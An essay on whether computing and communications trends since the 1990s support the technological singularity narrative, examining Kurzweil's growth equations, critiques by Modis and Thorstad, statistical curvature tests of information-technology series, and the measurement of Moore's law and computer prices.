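# Has progress in computing and communications since the 1990s borne out the singularity narrative?

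## What the singularity narrative claims and what would count as evidence

The technological singularity is a predicted time when machines more intelligent than people make technology change too fast for people to follow or foresee. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it by 2045. Much of the case for it starts from measured trends, such as the falling cost of calculation and data storage and the growth of the Internet. Data on computers and networks since the 1990s can show whether these trends have continued, but they don't measure everything the singularity involves, such as whether machines will become more intelligent than people.

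The term "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

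The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". If his argument holds at all, it holds even if computers improve slowly until someone switches on the first ultraintelligent one.

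*The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend on better hardware, and Vinge inferred from the steady improvement in hardware that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He considered it essential to the singularity and thought that without it people would get only a glut of new technology.

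Kurzweil (2001) focused on the acceleration itself in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement also rises, because each stage supplies better tools for building the next. He traced this pattern back to the origin of life and presented intelligent machines as one more stage in it.

### Kinds of growth

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, so its doubling time stays the same. Money at 7 percent compound interest, for example, doubles about every ten years. Growth is superexponential when the doubling time shrinks. One form is double exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially but the values stay finite at every date. Another is hyperbolic growth, in which the quantity is proportional to one divided by the time left until a fixed date.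 The formula gives infinity on that date, so it must fail there. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a limit.

Each kind of growth in the table starts at 1. After *t* steps, the columns equal 1 + *t*, 2^*t*, 2^(2^*t* − 1), 6/(6 − *t*) and, for an S-curve with a limit of 16, 16/(1 + 15 × 2^(−*t*)).

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
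| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 6 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 9.2 × 10^18 | no finite value | 13.0 |

After one step the exponential stands at 2 and the S-curve at 1.9. Ordinary measurement error would hide that gap, so early data are weak evidence of whether growth has a limit. The hyperbola can also mislead, because it is below even the straight line for most of the table. Yet it takes three steps to double, then one and a half, then three quarters, and it reaches infinity at step 6. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* reports that world population followed a hyperbola from about 1700, one that would reach infinity in 2030, but population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s.

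The singularity narrative does not require progress to become infinite, though its name can suggest that it does. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, explains the term by describing the rate of progress as a function that shoots off toward infinity. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrated the word with the curve 1/*x*, but he added that growth rates would remain finite and only look like a rupture to unenhanced human beings. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, likewise noted that nothing need become infinite, so a proof that infinite progress is impossible would not refute either account.

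Kurzweil's claim that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve" is harder to defend, because an exponential curve has no knee. The apparent bend moves when the scale of the vertical axis changes. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the curve becomes a straight line and the bend disappears.

### Four claims

The narrative bundles together four claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

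1. Measures of information technology improve exponentially.
2. Their growth rate itself rises, so that doubling times shrink.
3. This acceleration spreads to technology in general, to the economy and to daily life.
4. It ends in machine intelligence that improves itself.

The claims are logically independent. Disk capacity could double every two years for a century, which would satisfy claim 1 and contradict claim 2. Computers could become almost free while housing and medical care cost as much as ever. Good's machine could arrive after decades of slow hardware improvement. In practice, forecasts do link the claims, since Vinge dated the arrival of superhuman intelligence largely from the hardware trend.

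In his 2005 list of principles, Kurzweil gave separate doubling times for the power of information technology, about one year, and for the rate of "paradigm shift", his term for technical innovation in general, ten years. A graph of computer prices cannot establish the ten-year figure.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

The ten-year figure carries the best-known statement in the whole literature. Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. Suppose that in 2000 the world makes one year of progress per calendar year. Let the rate be 2 throughout the first decade, 4 throughout the second, and so on up to 1,024 in the tenth. Then the century yields

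10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years.

The same steps give his figure of 25 calendar years for a century of progress, with 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the first half of the third.

The total depends heavily on how the doublings are counted. If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the century yields about 14,800 years, and if each jump waits until the decade's end, it yields 10,230. Extending the original steps backwards gives the twentieth century 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/512), or almost exactly 20 years, the figure in Kurzweil's 2005 book. The ratio between the two centuries is 1,024 under any of these conventions because the rate is assumed to double ten times per century, so the startling result only restates the assumption.

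*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, extended the assumption into the past. Doubling every decade means growth of about 7 percent a year. If that had always been the rate, people would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before. Kurzweil avoids this result by holding that the rate doubled more slowly in earlier ages, which leaves more progress in the distant past. But if the twentieth century was worth 20 years of progress at the rate reached in 2000, and the rate doubled every ten years, then the 1990s brought as much progress as the previous nine decades, which produced aviation, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

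The claim is true, even too modest, for the number of calculations a dollar buys, but plainly false for life expectancy. The calculation gives no unit for "progress", so nobody can check the total until someone supplies one.

Kurzweil offered a rough measure, the interval between major events in the history of life and technology. He took the events from fifteen lists of milestones and plotted each interval against how long ago it began, on logarithmic axes. The points fall near a straight line. However, choosing the milestones still requires judgment, and the line does not show a ten-year doubling. If each gap is a roughly constant share of the time between the event and the present, the frequency of events grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at whatever date the chart treats as the present.

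### Which evidence bears on which claim

Long series of prices, speeds and capacities are direct evidence for or against claim 1, that information technology improves exponentially. Kurzweil argued that each paradigm, meaning one technical way of doing a job, follows an S-curve, and that a successor takes over as it levels off. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval (about two years, in the 1975 version). He counted it as the fifth paradigm in computing and expected it to end by 2019, so a slowdown in chip density alone would not refute him. He would be refuted by a lasting slowdown in price-performance, the amount of capability that a fixed sum buys. However, he did not specify how long the slowdown would have to last, which is a real weakness because an advocate can read any plateau as a pause before the next paradigm.

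A rising growth rate, claim 2, is much harder to establish. Kurzweil reported that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Testing this requires a series long enough to distinguish a change in the doubling time from noise, and the result depends on which machines are included. A perfectly straight line on a logarithmic axis supports exponential growth but counts against a rising growth rate, though people sometimes cite it as support for the whole narrative. Kurzweil's proposed mechanism offers another way to test the claim. He argued that more money goes into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the acceleration should fade if that spending stops growing.

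Claim 3, the spread to everything else, needs evidence from outside the computer industry. The economist Arnold Kling, writing at Econlib (2005), used productivity growth as the measure. If innovation doubles every decade, he reasoned, productivity growth should double too, from 3.5 percent a year in the decade ending in 2005 to 7 percent in the next and 14 percent in the one after. Kling also asked how anyone would know that such growth was coming before it had nearly arrived. On his own figures, though, national accounts would show the jump from 3.5 to 7 percent within a decade.

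However, a missing jump would not prove that innovation had failed to accelerate. Barkley Rosser, another economist, pointed out in the comments that research may have diminishing returns, since patents had multiplied for decades while productivity growth changed little. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which growth in computation and artificial intelligence makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether an economy crosses it depends on how readily information can replace conventional inputs. If every house still needs a fixed amount of land, timber and labour, cheaper computation soon stops making houses cheaper. His tests suggested that the boundary was not near.

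Critics who call recent change "incremental" also dispute the spread to daily life, though most of them accept the hardware curves. They mean that new products do old jobs better, whereas earlier inventions made new things possible. Robert Schwartz, a reader commenting at Econlib, gave the example of aircraft. The Boeing 747 was a different kind of machine from the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft, while the 787 is an improved 747. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, made a similar case by comparing his own lifetime with his grandmother's. This is a good objection to anyone who infers upheaval from transistor counts. But the distinction isn't sharp, since enough small improvements in bandwidth turn a network that can carry text into one that can carry films. Incremental change can also be fast, since a chip maker that takes one modest step every two years produces exponential growth.

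Evidence for claim 4, that machine intelligence will improve itself, has to come from research on artificial intelligence. The main test is whether each generation of systems reduces the time or effort needed to build the next, after allowing for the extra people, chips and money used. Price series cannot settle the claim, and Kurzweil himself called hardware with the capacity of a brain necessary but not sufficient. He counted computer-aided design as feedback from one generation of machines to the next, but the loop Good described requires the machines to do the designing.

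Vinge, unusually for an advocate, also described what we would see if the singularity did not happen. If people could not automate increasingly complex design work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway. In 2005 he added failing software projects and hardware demand that lagged behind Moore's law as further signs. Levelling hardware performance is weaker evidence than he suggested, and weaker than the software signs, because transistors can reach physical limits while the programs that use them keep improving.

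## Kurzweil's growth equations and the statistical tests of them

Kurzweil supported claim 2, that the growth rate of information technology itself rises, with a set of equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The equations show what must be true for progress to accelerate, and they produce a curve that other researchers have compared with more than a century of data.

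### The derivation

The model starts with two quantities. *V* is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

*V* = *aW*

He also assumed that the rate at which knowledge grows, written d*W*/d*t*, is proportional to computing power:

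d*W*/d*t* = *bV*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

d*W*/d*t* = *abW*

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, here as *W* = *W*₀e^(*abt*), where *W*₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. The doubling time is 0.693/*ab*, so if *ab* is 0.35 per year, knowledge doubles about every two years. Since *a* and *b* are constants, the doubling time never changes, and so far the model implies only claim 1.

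To get acceleration, Kurzweil added the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumed that they grow exponentially at some rate *g*, so that *N* = *N*₀e^(*gt*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and computing power:

d*W*/d*t* = *bNV* = *abN*₀e^(*gt*)*W*

Dividing by *W* leaves a relative growth rate of *abN*, which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives

ln *W* = constant + (*abN*₀/*g*)e^(*gt*)

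where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of *W* grows exponentially, so *W* grows double exponentially.

All of the acceleration comes from growth in resources, *N*, and the doubling time halves only when resources double. In Kurzweil's own history of computing, the doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001, so his equations imply that resources tripled over that period. He put them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean that people spent some $300 billion a year on computing before 1950, when very few electronic computers existed. Actual spending must have risen far more than threefold, and if the growth rate only tripled in response, returns to spending diminished steeply, which the equations don't allow for.

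Another problem is that *W* has no unit and nobody measures it. Only *V* is observable, so researchers can use the data to test the curve the model produces but not its two assumptions.

### Why the model stops short of infinity

Kurzweil called *V* = *aW* a conservative assumption, because independent innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double computing power, together they quadruple it. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec had already set *V* = e^*W*, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. If people working unaided add to knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work, and knowledge grows in proportion to *V*, then *V* follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec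 thought e^*W* too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But he found that even the much weaker *V* = *W*² reaches infinity at a finite date, while *V* = *W* gives only an exponential.

Kurzweil's treatment of resources raises a similar problem. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asked why resources, *N*, should grow at their own steady rate instead of responding to knowledge, *W*. If *N* is proportional to *W*, the growth equation becomes the hyperbolic d*W*/d*t* = *kW*². Kurzweil's verbal argument requires some such response, because he held that people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective. His equations omit this feedback, and with it they would predict infinite knowledge in finite time.

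Kurzweil knew that any growth equation of the form d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*r*, with *r* greater than 1, reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejected these equations because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends matched a double exponential. The first reason is weak. *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) pointed out that a hyperbola can describe the past well even if nobody believes its end point, which only marks a date by which something must change. Its example was world population, which a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

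In place of a power law, Kurzweil offered a network effect. If a network has *n* users and is worth ln *n* to each of them, its total value is proportional to *n* ln *n*. This is more modest than the *n*² proposed by Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, since doubling the Internet does not double its value to someone already on it. Adding such a term to the growth of knowledge gives

d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

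for which the appendix prints the solution *W* = exp(e^*t*), where exp(*x*) means e^*x*. This is a slip. Differentiating exp(e^*t*) gives e^*t* × exp(e^*t*), and because e^*t* is ln *W*, that equals *W* ln *W*, without the extra *W*. To solve the equation as printed, let *u* = ln *W*. Then d*u*/d*t* = 1 + *u*, so *u* = *K*e^*t* − 1 and

*W* = exp(*K*e^*t* − 1)

where *K* depends on the starting value. For *W* = 1 at the start, *K* is 1, and the true solution is the printed one divided by e. Sandberg gives this version. The growth is double exponential either way, so the slip does no harm to the argument.

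A bigger worry for an advocate is that double exponential growth occupies only a narrow range between plain exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. The philosopher Toby Ord shows this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) by calculating how long a quantity *W* takes to reach infinity when it grows at a rate *f*(*W*). That time is the integral of 1/*f*(*W*) from the starting value upwards. For *W* ln *W*, which gives a double exponential, the integral is infinite, so *W* never reaches infinity. For *W*(ln *W*)^1.01 or *W*^1.01, it is finite.

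Ord also found a way to widen the band. Real improvement comes in steps, because people have to design, build and start using one generation of machines before it can help with the next. Suppose each generation adds the square of its capability. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but every value is finite, whereas the continuous equation d*W*/d*t* = *W*² with the same start reaches infinity after one unit of time. Growth in steps can reach infinity in finite time only if the steps shrink towards zero fast enough. For instance, if they lasted two years, then one, then six months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Chip factories take time to build, so there is surely a shortest possible step. This is a better defence of the double exponential than Kurzweil's, though it still assumes that improvement gets no harder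 from one generation to the next.

### When each idea costs more than the last

Economists usually drop that assumption. In a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, and which Ord uses as a starting point, ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Applied to Kurzweil's equation, and leaving out the losses from researchers duplicating one another's work, this gives

d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*^(1 − *β*)

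When *β* is zero, this is Kurzweil's model. When *β* is positive, each doubling of knowledge multiplies the resources needed for the next one by 2^*β*. The table shows what happens to *W* if knowledge starts out growing at 10 percent a year and resources grow at 5 percent (both continuously compounded).

| Years | Next doubling costs the same (*β* = 0) | 19 percent more (*β* = 0.25) | 41 percent more (*β* = 0.5) |
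|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 31 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 354,000 | 310 | 55 |
| 60 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 12,400 | 403 |

Only the first column shows double exponential growth. In the second, growth speeds up at first, then settles towards 20 percent a year. In the third, it stays at 10 percent because the extra resources only offset the rising cost of ideas. In general, the growth rate settles at *g*/*β*, so any positive *β*, however small, eventually turns Kurzweil's double exponential into an ordinary exponential. The steady doubling that people cite as evidence of accelerating returns is what we would see if ideas were getting harder to find and industry kept spending more to find them.

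Growth can still accelerate despite diminishing returns if computers supply the research labour. *N* then rises with *W*, the exponent on *W* becomes 2 − *β*, and growth is faster than exponential whenever *β* is below 1. Diminishing returns are therefore a serious problem for Kurzweil's equations, in which people supply the resources, but less of one for Good's loop, in which machines do.

The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts the loop. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving machines will rapidly become far more intelligent than people, on the grounds that its growth assumptions lack support. Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for an intelligence explosion, so most advocates assume faster growth. They also need that growth to last while intelligence increases by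 several powers of ten. Thorstad considers such sustained growth so unusual that it needs very strong evidence, and he finds only suggestive arguments.

Thorstad then gave reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that ideas become harder to find, which he compared to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In drug research, a billion dollars of spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argued that the difficulty comes from the problem and not from the people working on it, so machines would face it too. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit overall speed. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process runs only ten times faster. There are also physical limits. Chips overheat if they carry too much power, each new factory costs billions of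 dollars, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.

His last reason is that faster hardware may not make computers proportionately more intelligent. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cited research that found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. In that case, intelligence could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

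The bottleneck argument applies directly to Kurzweil's second assumption, that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Better computers may speed up chip design tenfold without doing the same for testing the chip or building the factory. The argument about linear gains is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by odds. Physical limits certainly exist, but that doesn't tell us whether growth has a factor of ten or a trillion left.

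Thorstad also criticised the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, a claim much like Kurzweil's second assumption. Chalmers supported it by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replied that one case from the start of a field cannot show that the proportion will hold later, when the easy discoveries are gone. Kurzweil has more evidence, since his price series covers a century, but it shows only that computing improved, not that better computers caused the improvement.

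### Chaining S-curves together

Kurzweil claimed that a new paradigm takes over as the old one levels off. He based this on the history of computing, from the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he had chosen data points to fit the curve he wanted, Kurzweil replied that adding more points makes the pattern clearer and reveals a cascade of S-curves, one for each paradigm.

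But a chain of S-curves does not automatically produce exponential growth. If each paradigm improves performance a hundredfold and a new one takes over every ten years, performance doubles about every eighteen months, indefinitely. If the successors arrive after ten, fifteen and then twenty years, growth slows, even though the chain still consists of S-curves. For double-exponential growth, successors have to arrive ever sooner or each bring a larger improvement than the last. The timing depends on something other than the S-curves, such as rising investment, so the chain describes how exponential growth could continue but does not explain why it should.

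There is also no guarantee that a new paradigm will follow the current one. All four transitions between Kurzweil's five paradigms succeeded, but a list of winning technologies would look like this however many others had failed. If each future transition had a 90 percent chance of happening on time, the chance that the next five all would is only 59 percent. The past record is still some evidence, however. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that stretches of a long performance series often look like S-curves but don't level off permanently. Optical lithography, which uses light to print circuits on chips, seemed to flatten at one point and then went on improving.

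The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis is the best-known defender of the opposite view. *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis 2011) mainly claims that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of some S-curve. Modis uses the logistic curve, in which growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains before its ceiling. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012), he calculated where the logistic and the exponential diverge. When the logistic has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent higher, which he considered a visible gap. A process at that point has only about a sevenfold increase left.

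The arithmetic is right, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If a trend still looks exponential, it has probably covered less than 13 percent of the distance, so its ceiling is *at least* seven times the present level and could be a million times. To get a maximum, Modis argued that a process below a tenth of its ceiling can't yet have a serious effect on society, just as a seedling that small may still be eaten by a rabbit. Computing doesn't fit that rule well. Modis expected at most an eightfold further rise in the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors, and he cited Poulson, a chip due in 2012, as a sign that the curve was bending. Poulson had 3.1 billion transistors. Thorstad puts the best chip of 2022 at 114 billion, about 37 times as many, although that chip came from Apple and joins two pieces of silicon. Modis also set ceilings for Internet use that proved far too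 low, at 72 percent of the American population, and at 33 percent outside the United States and the European Union within ten years.

Modis's argument about chains of S-curves is better. A series of small S-curves can add up to a larger one, as in the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries. The waves get bigger and longer until the midpoint of the larger curve, then smaller and shorter. Modis therefore takes shrinking intervals between successive products or paradigms as a sign that a technology is nearing its limits, whereas Kurzweil takes them as acceleration. To tell who is right, one also has to know how much each generation improves on the last, because on Modis's account the improvements shrink along with the intervals.

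Modis had also collected the fifteen lists of milestones that Kurzweil plotted, and drew the opposite conclusion from them. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the data. The exponential predicted new milestones on the scale of the Internet in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The logistic predicted the next in 2033. The exponential forecast has plainly failed, but its failure is little evidence for the logistic one. Modis admitted that some of the dates were his own guesses, and wondered whether milestones cluster near the present only because people remember recent events better.

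According to Modis, Kurzweil replied that his exponentials will eventually become S-curves, but that they will level off only after the singularity, too late to matter. The two therefore disagree about the height of the ceiling, which no one can determine by fitting the early part of a curve.

### Six series, tested for curvature

Whether growth has accelerated so far is an easier question, and it has had a proper statistical test. In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee assembled data on how information technology stores, moves and transforms information. They measured performance and cost for each of these three functions, which gave six series.

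| Task | Performance | Performance for the money | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Bits per unit of volume | Bits per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic and optical disks |
| Transport | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second per kilometre per dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computation | Instructions per second | Instructions per second per dollar | Mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits |

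Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each, which means assuming exponential growth and estimating its rate.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues checked that assumption in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). Like Koh and Magee, they used only record-breaking data points, those that beat all earlier ones. This suits patchy historical data because it requires knowing only the best machine of each period. But a series of records can't fall, and a stall at the very end of the data doesn't show, since a year without a record adds no point.

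When the researchers examined how far the points lay from the straight lines, they found two problems. The points curved away from the line, and neighbouring points tended to miss it in the same direction. The second problem matters because twenty points that err together carry less information than twenty independent ones, and a test that ignores this will be too confident. So they let the errors be correlated, with the correlation fading as the time between two points grows, and they replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

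*y* = (1 + *λ*(*p* + *qt*))^(1/*λ*)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, and *p* and *q* set the curve's level and pace. The shape parameter *λ* (lambda) determines the type of growth. As *λ* approaches zero, the curve becomes a plain exponential. A positive *λ* gives slower growth, and a negative one gives hyperbolic growth. The doubling time changes by 0.693 × *λ* years per year, so a *λ* of −0.05 shortens it by about four months every decade.

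In all six series *λ* was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential and concluded that doubling times had shrunk. This is the best evidence for claim 2, at least up to the end of the data. The six results are not fully independent, since performance and cost figures for the same task overlap heavily and all six series come from one compilation.

### Which kind of acceleration?

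Rejecting one curve doesn't establish another. Nagy and colleagues went on to fit two rivals to the hyperbola. One was Kurzweil's double exponential, in the form

log *y* = *ζ* + exp(*η* + *θt*)

which is the same as the equation for ln *W* derived above, with *θ* in the place of *g*, the growth rate of resources. The other was a two-piece exponential, in which growth runs at one constant rate until some date and at another constant rate afterwards. The computer chose the date, so that nobody could pick a convenient one.

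A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits better, whether or not it is closer to the truth. To allow for this, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth in kilobits per second. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to support a ranking, and the researchers did not rule out that the double exponential, which came third, might predict best.

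This is because the three curves almost coincide over the period with data and separate only afterwards. If progress follows a hyperbola or a double exponential, its growth rate has risen continuously and is still rising. If it follows a two-piece exponential, the growth rate rose once and has been constant since, so claim 2 would be true of the past century as a whole but false of the present. The economist William Nordhaus had found such a break around the Second World War in his own data on computing. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this reading because a model that allows one break gives no reason why there should not be more. That is a fair objection to forecasting with the model, but it doesn't make the break any less likely to have happened.

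The computer scientist Jim Gray had already divided the trend into three pieces. His 1999 lecture *What Next?* describes price-performance as doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics and every year since 1985. Kurzweil's figure for the first half of the 20th century was three years. Both men saw acceleration, but its size differs by more than a factor of two depending on how one reads the data on early machines, which are needed to tell a curve from a straight line.

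The list of candidate equations could also be longer. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of eight centuries of small arms, considers Kurzweil's double exponential alongside gentler forms in which the growth rate rises linearly or quadratically. The same ambiguity appears in economic history. Sandberg describes work by Robin Hanson, who found that a few exponential stages, corresponding to hunting, farming and industry, fit two million years of world output better than a hyperbola.

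For each series, the hyperbola implies a date on which performance becomes infinite. Nagy and colleagues calculated these dates and found the margins of error much too large for the dates to mean anything. Small errors in the curvature, *λ*, can shift the date by decades. If a hypothetical technology now doubles in performance every two years, its doubling time reaches zero in about 58 years with a *λ* of −0.05, 96 years with −0.03 and 41 years with −0.07. Nagy and colleagues also distinguished these dates from the technological singularity that Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about.

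The fit doesn't confirm Kurzweil's mechanism either, because the same paper derives its flexible curve without assuming that knowledge speeds the growth of further knowledge. It treats each innovation as a project with many independent requirements, complete only when the slowest one is done, and relates costs to the statistics of that waiting time. The result can be slower than exponential, exponential or faster, depending on how the waiting times are distributed. So even firm evidence of acceleration wouldn't show whether existing knowledge was speeding up further progress.

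### After the data end

Koh and Magee published in 2006 and gave prices in 2004 dollars, so the six series stop in the early 2000s, around the time that processor clock speeds stopped climbing. Two decades of newer data should separate the candidates well, because the curves diverge quickly beyond the fitted period. Doubling times should have kept shrinking if the hyperbola or the double exponential was right, and held steady if the two-piece exponential was right. Lengthening doubling times would count against all three.

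Later researchers have mostly added more technologies instead of extending these series. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes 73 performance measures that Magee and colleagues collected in 28 fields, including electric motors and medical scanners. The measures improved exponentially, but at widely varying rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* treats a constant yearly rate as the established long-run pattern and cites Koh and Magee's 2006 paper as evidence, although Nagy and colleagues had rejected constant rates using the same data. The two positions are closer than they look, because a slowly shrinking doubling time is hard to detect in a few decades of noisy measurements. A straight line can fit well even when a slightly curved one would fit better, so fitting only straight lines does not test for acceleration.

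Nagy, Farmer and Trancik also helped to compare laws of progress across 62 technologies, mostly in energy, chemicals and information technology, in a study that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) includes in its review of the field. The candidates included a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which they fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. An outside engineer quoted in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* called it surprising that the two fit past data equally well. They probably do so because production often grows exponentially, in which case both laws predict the same curve. Their predictions differ when production slows. Under Wright's law, time alone does not reduce costs, and costs fall at an accelerating rate only if cumulative production also grows at an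 accelerating rate.

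## The price of a calculation

In 2002 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that none of the common versions of Moore's law fits the historical record. Kurzweil replied the next year that the cost of a transistor had been halving every 1.6 years. They were using real data on different measures.

### Which Moore's law?

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, wrote in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He meant the chip with the lowest cost per component. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years and began counting components on the most complex chips instead. He never gave the popular figure of eighteen months, although Intel's website credited him with it until 2002. Later writers stretched Moore's law to cover processor speed, then the power of a whole computer, and finally the price of computing power.

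Tuomi tested these versions one at a time. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Processor speed, in instructions per second, took a little over three years to double between 1971 and 1995 and did not rise for three and a half years after 1982.

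Tuomi's conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid" goes too far. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The count therefore doubled every 24.5 months on average, almost exactly the two years Moore gave in 1975. Someone using the two-year rule in 1971 to forecast the year 2000 would have been off by only about a quarter. Tuomi was right that the growth was irregular, and that much of the late surge came from memory that Intel moved onto the processor. That change took one Celeron chip from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months.

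Prices are harder to measure because the product keeps changing. The median American desktop computer cost roughly twice as much in 1990 as in 1976, but computing had not become more expensive, because the later machine could do far more. Economists therefore use quality-adjusted prices, which separate a change in price from a change in what the machine can do. A matched-model index follows the price of one unchanged model over time. A hedonic index estimates what buyers pay for each feature. If a 100-megahertz computer costs $500 more than an otherwise identical 60-megahertz one, the extra speed is worth $500. A faster machine sold at last year's price therefore counts as a price cut.

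The studies Tuomi cited for the decades before 1985 mostly found quality-adjusted prices falling by 14 to 22 percent a year. Later studies, many of which covered personal computers, mostly found faster falls. The table gives a selection, with Kurzweil's figure for comparison.

| Product | Period | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1972–1984 | 14% | 55 months |
| Mainframes | 1951–1984 | 22% | 33 months |
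| Personal computers | 1982–1988 | 28% | 25 months |
| Microprocessors | 1985–1996 | 35% | 19 months |
| Desktop computers, one method | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |
| Personal computers, another method | 1995–2000 | 17% | 45 months |
| One transistor (Kurzweil) | up to 2003 | 35% | 19 months |

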